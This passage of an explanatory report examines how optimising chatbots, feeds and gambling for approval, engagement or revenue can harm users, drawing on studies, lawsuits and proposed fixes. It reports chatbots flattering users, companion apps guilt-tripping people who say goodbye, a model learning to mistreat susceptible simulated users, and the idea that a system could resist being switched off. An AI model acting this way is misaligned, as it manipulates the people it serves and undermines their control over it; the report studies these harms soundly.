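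The estimate could be too low or too high, because someone can depend on a chatbot without writing anything that reveals it, and software can mistake a joke or a short story for attachment. OpenAI also chose the definition and has an interest in a low number. Even so, both the estimate and the conversation study suggest that strong attachment is rare but affects a large number of people. OpenAI didn't assess whether anyone had lost control of their use, so the estimate isn't a rate of addiction.

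### What people who call themselves addicted describe

To learn what loss of control might look like, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. They came from 14 forums and dated from between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025. Shen and colleagues sorted the experiences into three types:

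- Escapist roleplay: people become absorbed in stories that they act out with the chatbot.
- Pseudosocial companionship: people become attached to the chatbot as a friend or partner.
- Epistemic rabbit holes: people can't stop asking questions and following up the answers.

In all three types, according to Shen and colleagues, the chatbot lets people get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. Users said that their chatbot use conflicted with other parts of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to stop. Several cases involved sexual content. Different ways of quitting helped different people, and finding a substitute activity seemed to work best for those absorbed in roleplay.

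The rabbit holes show that people can feel hooked without feeling attached. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that among people who used ChatGPT for longer, those given impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own. A chatbot that never expressed affection might still be hard to stop using if each answer made the next question more interesting.

In 2025 Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, made an emotional appeal to users who tried to delete their accounts. A message warned that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". Shen and colleagues quote the message but don't measure whether it kept anyone from leaving.

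Their study can't show how common addiction is, because the researchers searched for posts on the subject. It also relies on people's own descriptions, which the coders couldn't check, and the coders' backgrounds were in computer science. Some posters may have had a bad habit and called it an addiction, as many Instagram users do. But conflict and relapse are closer to what clinicians look for than time spent or sadness at the end of a trial, so at least some users probably have a serious problem.

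Knowing about the risk doesn't necessarily make people stop. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Many had thought carefully about the dangers and tried to manage them by regulating their own use. They wanted some rules, but not a ban. But Eom and colleagues recruited them from online communities devoted to AI companions, so anyone who had quit in disgust was unlikely to take part.

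### When OpenAI retired GPT-4o

After OpenAI reversed the April update, the earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT, and some users became very fond of it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

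Eom and colleagues describe the reaction as grief, and compare it with the distress of Replika users when the company removed erotic roleplay in 2023. People had spent months shaping a companion's personality, then lost it overnight because of a company's product decision.

This is good evidence of dependence but much weaker evidence of addiction, because people can also grieve for something that was good for them. Those who protested were the most attached, so their reaction doesn't show how the typical user felt.

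OpenAI, though, could easily see the protests as praise. A company that judges a model by how strongly people object to losing it will count dependence in the model's favour.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Fang and colleagues found that, on average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less at the end of the month. Both changes were about 0.02 points on their scales. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain either change.

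Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a further study lasting a week, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation with the companion. The benefit seemed to come largely from feeling heard. However, this evidence mostly concerns how people feel straight after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found an immediate lift, but it faded over four weeks, and average emotional health did not change.

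The strongest evidence of lasting benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. In a 2025 trial led by Michael Heinz, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used Therabot for four weeks or stayed on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average among Therabot users with depression, much more than on the waiting list. However, people on a waiting list know they aren't getting help yet, which can make a treatment look better than it is. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety.

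The Therabot trial shows that talking to a chatbot about one's feelings can be good for people. But Therabot's makers trained it on therapeutic conversations written with the help of experts, rather than on users' approval, so the trial doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings would have the same benefit.

Chatbots may also have saved lives. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were volunteers describing their own experience, and nobody can know what they would have done without the chatbot. The same uncertainty applies to claims that a chatbot caused a death, so it would be inconsistent to believe one kind of account and dismiss the other.

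### Lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February after months of intensive conversations with one of its characters. She alleged that the product's design had made him emotionally dependent, and that this contributed to his death. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the Constitution.

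In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. As a result, no jury will decide whether Garcia's account of her son's death was right, and the settlement isn't an admission or a finding that it was.

OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued the company over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and fostered his dependence on it. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

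Seven more lawsuits followed in California the same month, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to release despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

These complaints allege the most serious harm attributed to chatbots, but they are hard to use as evidence about optimisation. Each side quotes the parts of the conversations that help its case. Suicide usually has several causes, and some of the young people had been struggling before they became heavy users. To connect a death with optimisation for approval, a plaintiff would need to show that the training made the chatbot more validating, and that a chatbot without that training would have answered differently. A company's internal tests could help show this. A trial might make those tests public, but a settlement usually doesn't.

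## Which harms come from optimising the proxy, and who bears them

When a death follows months of conversation with a chatbot, the cause could be the way a company trained it, an illness the user already had, or both. Milder harms raise the same problem. There is good reason to blame the optimisation of a proxy if four things are true:

1. The measure and the benefit come apart, so that the measure rises or stays high while people are no better off.
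2. The system earns rewards for raising the measure.
3. The harm grows with optimisation pressure.
4. The same product does less of the harm when it has a different objective.

To test whether optimisation pressure causes harm, studies have to compare more strongly optimised systems with less strongly optimised ones. Comparing heavy users with light users isn't enough. If heavy users are worse off, that may only mean that the product is harmful in large amounts, as home-brewed beer is even though nobody has optimised it.

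The table applies the test to opioids, feeds, chatbots and gambling. It includes gambling because economists often treat a gambler's losses as the price of her entertainment. On that view, a bookmaker's revenue is a proxy for how much fun its customers had, even though bookmakers don't usually claim to measure their customers' wellbeing.

| Case | Do measure and benefit come apart? | Does the system earn rewards for the measure? | Does harm grow with pressure? | Does another objective do less harm? |
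|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids and pain scores | Yes, surveys close before long-term use shows | Weakly, through about 0.05% of Medicare payments | Not shown; prescribing peaked as the payments began | Perhaps; cancer centres assessed pain closely with lower opioid costs |
| Feeds and engagement | Yes, many people want to use them less | Yes | Ranking increases use; its effect on harm is unclear | Chronological feeds reduce use; their effect on harm is unclear |
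| Chatbots and approval | Yes, users liked an update that OpenAI withdrew | Partly, since approval is one signal among several | Yes in simulations; unclear in real users | Yes for bad shopping advice; untested for dependence |
| Gambling and revenue | Yes, for many of the heaviest losers | Yes | Harm grows with spending; nobody has isolated pressure | Unclear |

None of the four passes completely. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment comes closest to a proper test of a different objective, but nobody has run a similar experiment that measures dependence. For feeds, that would mean training two versions on different objectives and measuring how much control people had over their use of each.

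### Harms that follow from the proxy

The most direct harm is use without benefit, which adds as much to viewing time as use that people are glad of.

The time people spend on these products is often taken from sleep or other people. Ifländer and colleagues argue that a companion chatbot could also damage the friendships themselves. Friendships involve misunderstandings and making up afterwards, and someone used to a companion that never takes offence may lose patience with people who do. Their friends would then be harmed without ever having used the chatbot. This is plausible, but the effect hasn't been measured.

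A system can also create a need for itself, as in Critch and Russell's story of the email helper. They add that a system with such an objective has an incentive to stop the user from turning it off.

Constant approval can weaken a person's judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot's support also made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, which harms the other person too.

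Optimising for engagement encourages different harms from optimising for ratings. Engagement targets reward a system for wasting users' time, keeping them up late and making them feel they need it. Ratings targets reward it for flattering users and hiding its failures, but not for keeping them up late, since a user can give a top rating and then log off. Ratings can even discourage wasteful use if the company asks for them at the end of a session. A company that optimises for both could produce a chatbot that flatters people and also keeps them talking.

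### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Some people need a product only because everyone around them has it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured this in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much money they would want to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would want if the researchers were also paying the other participants at their university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, to have all the participants at their university deactivate together. The researchers said they might carry out some of these choices with real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

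| What students were valuing, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Their own access, while others kept theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Their own access, with others also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone's access, including their own | −$24 | −$6 |

The average user of TikTok or Instagram would pay to get rid of the app for everybody. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would prefer that the app didn't exist.

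In the researchers' framework, the gap between the top and bottom rows, $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram, is the cost of being without the app when others have it. Using the $55 to measure how much good TikTok does would count that cost as a benefit. The estimates of social media's value that Allcott and colleagues cite may have the same flaw.

Students in the experiment may have doubted that the apps would be switched off. The researchers said they would do this for everyone only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and students put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so disbelief probably didn't produce the result. The exact share of trapped users is less certain. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 57%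 of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it, but only 33% of TikTok users said the same of TikTok, well below the 60% implied by the payments.

Only 5% of students wanted a world without map apps, so they weren't simply hostile to their phones. Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using a platform they wished would disappear. It was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. College students may care more about missing out than most people do.

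Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people with perfect self-control could fall into this trap, so it doesn't require addiction. It doesn't require an optimised feed either, so by the test above most of the harm might not come from the proxy. But a company can increase use of its product by making life without it more unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark texts from people without an iPhone, which embarrass some teenagers. Nobody has measured how much of the $79 comes from design choices like this.

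### Harms with other causes

Pain scores in patient satisfaction surveys can cause overdoses only by leading doctors to prescribe more opioid pills, since they don't make each pill more dangerous. The evidence that they increased prescribing is mixed.

Deceptive marketing is deliberate. Purdue misled doctors because it wanted to sell OxyContin, and it would have had the same motive even if hospitals had never recorded pain scores.

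Prior distress is harder to separate from the effects of optimisation, because distressed people may use a product more. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations between chatbots and people who had suffered bad outcomes, in which the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages. Without the same figure for people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether sycophancy contributed to those outcomes.

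Even when heavy users were already vulnerable, the system is partly responsible for the harm. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day provides eight times as much feedback as someone who talks to it for half an hour. His loneliness may explain why he started, but a company that learns equally from all its conversations will shape the product largely around people like him.

### Why averages hide harm

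Suppose 100 people use an app for 30 minutes a day and rate it 3.8 out of 5. The company releases an update that most of them slightly prefer but that badly hurts five. Two of the five lose their jobs and quit the app, and the other three can't stop using it. All the numbers are invented, and wellbeing is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| After the update | 95 unharmed users | 3 harmed users who stay | 2 harmed users who quit |
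|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 4.0 | 4.5 | None |
| Minutes a day | 30 | 240 | 0 |
| Change in wellbeing | +0.5 | −20 | −20 |

The average rating rises from 3.8 to 4.02 and total use rises by 19%. But average wellbeing falls by about half a point, because the five people lose 100 points in total and the other 95 gain only 47.5.

The two who quit no longer appear in the ratings, but the average would still have risen, to 3.85, if all five had stayed and given the app one star. The three who stayed now account for a fifth of all use, so a company that studied its most engaged customers to learn what people like would be studying the people it had hurt.

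Measuring wellbeing directly doesn't solve the problem if researchers report only the average. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, this update lowers the average by about 0.03 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, which found no average effect on emotional health, had a margin of error of 0.05. A result like that is compatible with serious harm to one user in twenty, but also with no harm to anybody, so it shouldn't count as evidence of hidden victims. Researchers need to look at individuals, such as the 23.0% in the trial who came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

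Optimisation alone can also concentrate harm on a small share of users. Williams and colleagues' model learned to mistreat only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded mistreatment.

Harm also tends to appear late. A company that compares two versions of its product over a month will see extra use or spending straight away, but a user kept awake by one version in March may not lose her job until October. By then the company will have released several more versions, and nobody will connect her dismissal with that version.

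### Gambling, where the data are better

Online bookmakers and casinos record every bet, so researchers can measure how much these businesses depend on a few customers. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed 139,152 British accounts at seven large operators over the year to June 2019 and ranked customers by how much they staked.

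| Customers, ranked by total stakes | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.51% |

The half of customers who spent least brought the gambling operators very little revenue. Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 over the year. They won most of that back, so a typical loss was a few thousand pounds. The median British household then had £29,400 a year to spend after tax.

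Concentrated spending isn't proof of harm. Many ordinary businesses depend on their biggest customers, and Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers provided 67% of sales on average. They also cite Australian research in which only 7–12% of people who gambled above recommended limits came to harm. Some of the top 1% are presumably rich people who enjoy gambling.

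To link gambling spending with harm, researchers need to see the rest of a person's finances. *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, by Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, used anonymous records from Lloyds, a large British bank. In 2018, customers who gambled electronically spent a median of £125 over the year and a mean of £1,345. The mean was much higher because a small number of people spent very heavily. The table shows how outcomes differed when gambling made up 10 percentage points more of a person's monthly spending, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and income.

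| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Missing a mortgage payment | +97.5% |
| Taking a payday loan | +51.5% |
| Nights awake, judged by spending between 1am and 5am | +11.5% |
| Social activities | −9% |

Many of these links became stronger once gambling took up more than about 3.6% of a person's monthly spending. Among 44-year-old women, 50 in 10,000 non-gamblers died over about five years, compared with 69 in 10,000 of those whose gambling took up 30% of their spending. A smaller study, *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm* (Zendle and Newall, 2024), matched bank data with a questionnaire on gambling problems. Unharmed gamblers in that study lost an average of £16.41 a month, while those at highest risk lost £208.91.

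Gambling may not have caused all of this, since people whose lives are going wrong may gamble more. Muggleton and colleagues measured financial outcomes a month after the gambling, which helps a little to establish cause, but heavy gambling usually lasts much longer than a month. Better evidence comes from American states that legalised sports betting at different times. After legalisation, people ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often, according to research summarised by the University of Michigan (2026). The damage fell mostly on households already short of money.

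These studies show that gambling harms people, but they provide less evidence about optimisation. Bookmakers do apply pressure by profiling their online customers, sending free bets to those who look profitable and restricting those who tend to win. A trial that withdrew free bets from randomly chosen customers would show how much harm those bets add.

Norway is a rough comparison, because a state-owned monopoly runs most legal gambling there and capped each customer's losses at 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month in 2019. Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024), in *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, found that the top 1% of losers accounted for 17.9% of losses, less than half the British figure. But about two-thirds of Norwegian losses came from lotteries, most of which depend less on heavy players. On the main sports betting game the top 1% accounted for 30.8%, close to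 the 34.9% in Britain. On online casino games, which are mostly slots, the figure was 16.3%, compared with 40.7% for British slots. The two studies also ranked customers differently, so only large gaps, like the one for slots, are meaningful.

Losses were least concentrated on Norway's gambling terminals, which had much lower loss caps. On one type of terminal, the largest loss anyone made in the year was exactly twelve times the monthly limit, so the cap limited at least one person's losses. But the study didn't measure harm, and capping losses doesn't change the objective being optimised.

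Researchers disagree about how far to focus on the heaviest gamblers. *Scaling Up the Evidence* (Murphy and Muggleton, 2025) describes a shift over the past decade away from treating harm as the problem of a small minority. In Britain in 2024, 2.7% of people had a gambling problem and a further 11.9% were at risk of one, according to official figures quoted in Money and Mental Health's *First line of defence* (2025). Small harms to many people can add up. In the app example, if the 95 had each lost half a point instead of gaining it, their combined loss would have been almost half that of the five.

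Feeds and chatbots probably depend less on their heaviest users than casinos do. A gambler can lose a thousand times as much as the median customer, but the day is too short for anyone to watch a thousand times as much video as the median viewer. A chatbot company that charges everyone the same monthly fee may even lose money on people who use its chatbot all night. It could still harm them, but it would have less to gain from it.

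### Where the opioid comparison fails

Opioids illustrate how a score can miss a harm that comes later, but they are a poor guide to the harms of apps and chatbots. Deleting an app may make someone anxious or lonely, but it doesn't cause the physical illness of opioid withdrawal, and watching video clips can't cause a fatal overdose. Families suing chatbot companies allege that the chatbots' replies contributed to deaths, which would be a different mechanism and would need different evidence.

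Many people can also leave an app without much difficulty, like the Facebook and Instagram users who stayed away for a week in return for $25. Leaving is harder for others, partly because their friends keep using the app. A student who gives up TikTok suffers more if her friends are still on it, whereas a patient's opioid withdrawal is no worse if her neighbours are still taking pills.

Gambling is a closer comparison because it can become an addiction without any drug. But its worst effects come largely through debt, and few people go into debt by scrolling.

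A company can also quickly change what it optimises. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while American opioid prescribing took years to fall. This speed can also do harm, since the flattering version had reached users almost as fast. A new objective doesn't reverse what has already happened to people who used the old version. If a man has stopped calling his sister because he talks to a chatbot every evening, retraining the chatbot won't by itself make him start calling her again.

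## Better measures, limits on use and legal rules

Changing the objective early enough could protect people who haven't yet been harmed, though it can't undo past harm. The simplest change is to stop rewarding the harmful measure, as the American government did when it dropped pain scores from hospital payments. A feed still has to rank posts by something, so its makers need a better measure, a safer way of optimising it, or a product that is easier to stop using.

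### What happened when Facebook and YouTube changed their measures

To develop its "meaningful social interactions" measure, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content had led to interactions they found meaningful, then trained software to predict the answers, according to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. A related change to Facebook's videos cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, but Facebook published nothing on whether users were better off.

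According to leaked documents described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and compared users of the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. General wellbeing was the same in both groups. In another internal study, hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but didn't change wellbeing.

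These results don't prove that ranking has no effect on wellbeing. The comparison group's friends and favourite publishers were presumably adapting to the new ranking too, so some effects would have reached both groups. Cunningham and colleagues, who include staff from several platforms, say that ranking changes typically move broad measures like wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Most experiments can't detect an effect that small. Narrow questions work better. If a company is worried about lost sleep, asking people whether they stayed up later than they meant to would be more useful than asking how satisfied they are with life.

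YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019). YouTube later explained that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. Because most people don't answer, software predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

This is better than counting all viewing equally, but it wouldn't help the woman who watches short videos until she is too tired to work properly. She gives four stars, so her two hours a night would all count as valued. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms find it hard to get people to choose anything below four on a five-point scale. One platform also told them that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Such predictions account for about 4%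 of the variation, so a feed that ranks by them is using a rough guess at people's ratings.

YouTube itself accepts that satisfaction isn't enough. A viewer may be very happy with videos claiming the Earth is flat, so the company overrides satisfaction ratings with separate judgements of quality when it recommends news and information.

### Training chatbots for long-term wellbeing

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that each chatbot company offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to turn it on. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding, where people can judge an answer straight away.

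Their main example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can stop the user from facing the likely truth, even though no individual reply deserves a bad score.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three training signals, which the table lists from cheapest to most expensive. The last column shows how each could become another misleading proxy.

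| Training signal | What it would reward | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Features of each reply | Replies that, for example, invite the user to see another person's side | The chatbot adds a stock question about the other person's feelings to every reply |
| Predicted outcomes | Conversations that a second model expects to turn out well | The chatbot learns what the second model overrates |
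| Actual outcomes | Conversations that leave people with less regret or greater clarity | The chatbot persuades people that their bad decisions were good ones |

Actual outcomes are the hardest measure to fake, as Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment showed once buyers learned what they had bought. Delaying feedback is less useful against dependence, because dependent users may still sincerely say that the chatbot helps them.

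A company can partly protect itself by keeping some good measures out of training. Suppose it trains a chatbot to reduce users' regret after two weeks, and separately checks their sleep and their control over their use. If regret falls but sleep and control get worse, the company has a warning that its new target is failing. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-up surveys only to evaluate chatbots at first, and training on them once researchers have validated them. They suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But the protection weakens if the company tries fifty versions and always releases the one that scores best on the check, because the check then becomes a target too.

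Another objection is privacy, because a company has to collect sensitive information to notice that someone is losing sleep or relying on a chatbot for ordinary decisions. Anderson and colleagues say the company should collect as little as possible, and only with permission. They add that companies already optimise for measures such as retention, which can also affect people's lives, without anyone auditing the results. This is a fair reply, but people who are hiding a problem are probably among the least likely to opt in. The paper is a proposal, so it has no results from a chatbot trained this way.

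### Return visits as evidence of benefit

Because survey responses are sparse, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta look for a better signal in users' behaviour in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They build on Kleinberg and colleagues' division of the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. They assume that a session that leaves someone wanting more makes them likely to return soon, while a valuable session makes them more likely to return even long afterwards.

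Their model adds up the effects of all her past sessions:

Rate of visits at time t = μ + sum over past sessions of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−s))]

Here μ is her basic rate of visits and s is the time of a past session. That session triggers α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through its value to her, and these effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. In most of the simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time, 2% of the effect of impulse remained and 37% of the effect of value.

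Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, software can work out both effects from the timing of visits and the content of each session. It can then recommend what the user values. In simulations, their method chose items with the highest possible value, while a system that optimised a mixture of impulse and value achieved little more than half that value if the two conflicted even slightly.

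The method needs a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, and a real person who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many. A company could combine data from similar people, as the researchers suggest, but the estimates would then describe the group rather than each person.

Dependence is a bigger problem for the method, which can tell impulse from value only because impulse fades faster. Its errors became very large when the two faded at the same rate. The woman with the companion app keeps returning to it because past use has made evenings without it unpleasant. Software that attributed this lasting effect to value would count her use as beneficial and recommend more of the same. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour.

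Return visits can still help detect content that people tire of. Facebook once turned off some of its filters for low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. A company that waited for the two-year result would therefore have had a commercial reason to restore the filters.

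### Recommenders that discourage long sessions

In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) included addictive behaviour in the simulation itself, defining it as failing to follow the best long-term strategy. Their simulated users learned partly by habit and partly by planning ahead. A recommender offered them four kinds of content and learned which they accepted. It found the most rewarding content and steered users towards addictive behaviour. Users who relied on planning were more likely to avoid this. When the researchers hid the healthy option, many more users became addicted, including those who planned.

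The 2025 study showed how the problem could arise but didn't include a safer design for comparison. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using a recommender with two parts. One part earned a point when a user accepted a recommendation and lost a point when the user rejected it. The other earned a point when a user avoided content and lost one for prolonged use.

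With an ordinary engagement-maximising system, most simulated users who found nearly all the content addictive ended up addicted. The two-part system reduced addiction, but many users left the platform over time. When both parts learned from every interaction, more users settled into a mixture of short sessions and healthy activities, and the researchers say this didn't sacrifice engagement.

The result suggests that a company might be able to keep its users without addicting them. But the researchers decided in advance that long sessions could be harmful, while a real company would have to find out which long sessions are harmful. A rule against long sessions would penalise a retired man who happily plays chess for five hours and miss someone who checks an app for thirty seconds two hundred times a day.

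### Systems that are uncertain what users want

A more fundamental approach is to stop treating any measure as the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what determines it. The robot starts with a range of possibilities for what the person wants and learns from what she does. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to find out what she wants and she has a reason to teach it.

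Suppose a woman asks an assistant for another episode at midnight. Before she asks, the assistant treats it as equally likely that she wants to keep watching and that she would rather sleep. It expects her to ask for another episode 90% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, because tired people often ask anyway. Her request therefore raises the probability that she wants to watch from 50% to 69%. If playing the episode is worth 1 when she wants it and −3 when she would rather sleep, its expected value is −0.23, so the assistant does better to ask whether she still wants to stay up.

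If the assistant had assumed that people request only what they want, it would have played the episode without asking. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should infer from a person's action depends on how that person makes choices in general. An assistance game therefore works only as well as its model of the user, and an assistant whose model ignored impulse or craving would mistake a user's dependence for what the user wants.

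The 2016 definition also assumes that what the person wants is fixed. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could succeed by soothing her health worries until she was content to eat badly.

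Even with complete information about what Alice wanted on both occasions, the assistant would still have to decide which of her wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single course of action is best by the standards of every person Alice might become. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

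### Reminders, limits and defaults

Reminders are easy to add but also easy to ignore. TikTok introduced a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes. It reduced their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people set their own limits, which were harder to override and worked much better.

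A pause before an app opens may also work better than a reminder halfway through. In a 2023 study, David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 people who used one sec, a tool that makes them wait and then asks whether they still want to open the app. They decided not to 36% of the time. By the sixth week, they tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first. However, the participants had chosen to install the tool, and the study had no control group.

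The purpose of a break matters too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines as they keep watching, and suggests breaks to maximise long-run engagement. Such a system could spare people some tedious viewing, but that objective gives no reason to suggest a break to someone whose interest never declines, even if she badly needs one.

Defaults affect far more people than optional controls do. According to a Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to turn on the setting, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Even a good wellbeing mode may therefore do little if users have to find it in a menu.

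One promising default for chatbots is a less companionable style. Judging by Kirk and colleagues' trial, making a company's standard chatbot somewhat less warm would probably reduce users' attachment without making the chatbot less useful. It is not known whether this would also help people control their use.

### Who decides when a user has had enough

Adults may reasonably resent software designed to limit how long they watch or chat. A widower who talks to a chatbot all evening might know the risks and still prefer it to the television. Repeated prompts from the chatbot to join a club would impose someone else's idea of a good life on him.

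Anderson and colleagues try to answer this objection by letting users choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would explain its disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change modes. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because labels and defaults still influence people.

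The stronger reply is that a feed without limits isn't neutral, because autoplay also makes a decision for the user. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment chose to limit themselves when they could. For many adults, the best compromise is probably a limit they choose in advance and can't cancel until the next day. This keeps them from dropping the limit on impulse, and leaves the widower free to set none. It is less suitable for children, or for people who are already too dependent to want a limit.

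### What chatbot companies say they optimise for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But in the same post OpenAI said it looks at whether people return each day, week or month as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and by that measure a lonely man who can't get through an evening without ChatGPT would also count as a success.

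That November, The New York Times reported that an internal OpenAI memo had set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal gives staff a reason to favour versions that bring people back, though it isn't a training objective and new users would also count towards it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any measurement of what its break reminders achieve.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a constitution in January 2026 describing how it wants Claude to behave. The constitution says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Whether people would endorse their reliance is a better standard than daily visits, but it is much harder to measure. The constitution also describes intended behaviour, so it doesn't show how a trained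 model behaves.

Outsiders can test what a chatbot says, but they can't see how a company weighs return visits when it chooses between versions. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3. Cheng and colleagues also independently tested both companies' models for sycophancy, though all the models in these tests are now out of date.

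Companies that make AI companions have made similar promises. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, argued in a 2024 talk that companies should design AI companions for human flourishing instead of engagement. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. Five of them, including Replika, responded to an average of 37% of farewells with messages meant to make the user feel guilty, curious or needed. In the paper's experiments, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

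The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently let people leave. But the apps differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that Flourish avoided the tactics because it was designed for wellbeing.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This takes the product away from them instead of improving what it is optimised for, and it works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

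In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm. Unlike outside researchers, the commission can demand internal records.

### California's rules

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) became law in 2024. It prohibits companies from giving an "addictive feed" to someone they know is a minor unless a parent consents. From 1 January 2027, companies will have to take reasonable steps to determine who is a minor. The Act also limits minors to an hour a day of such a feed unless a parent changes the setting.

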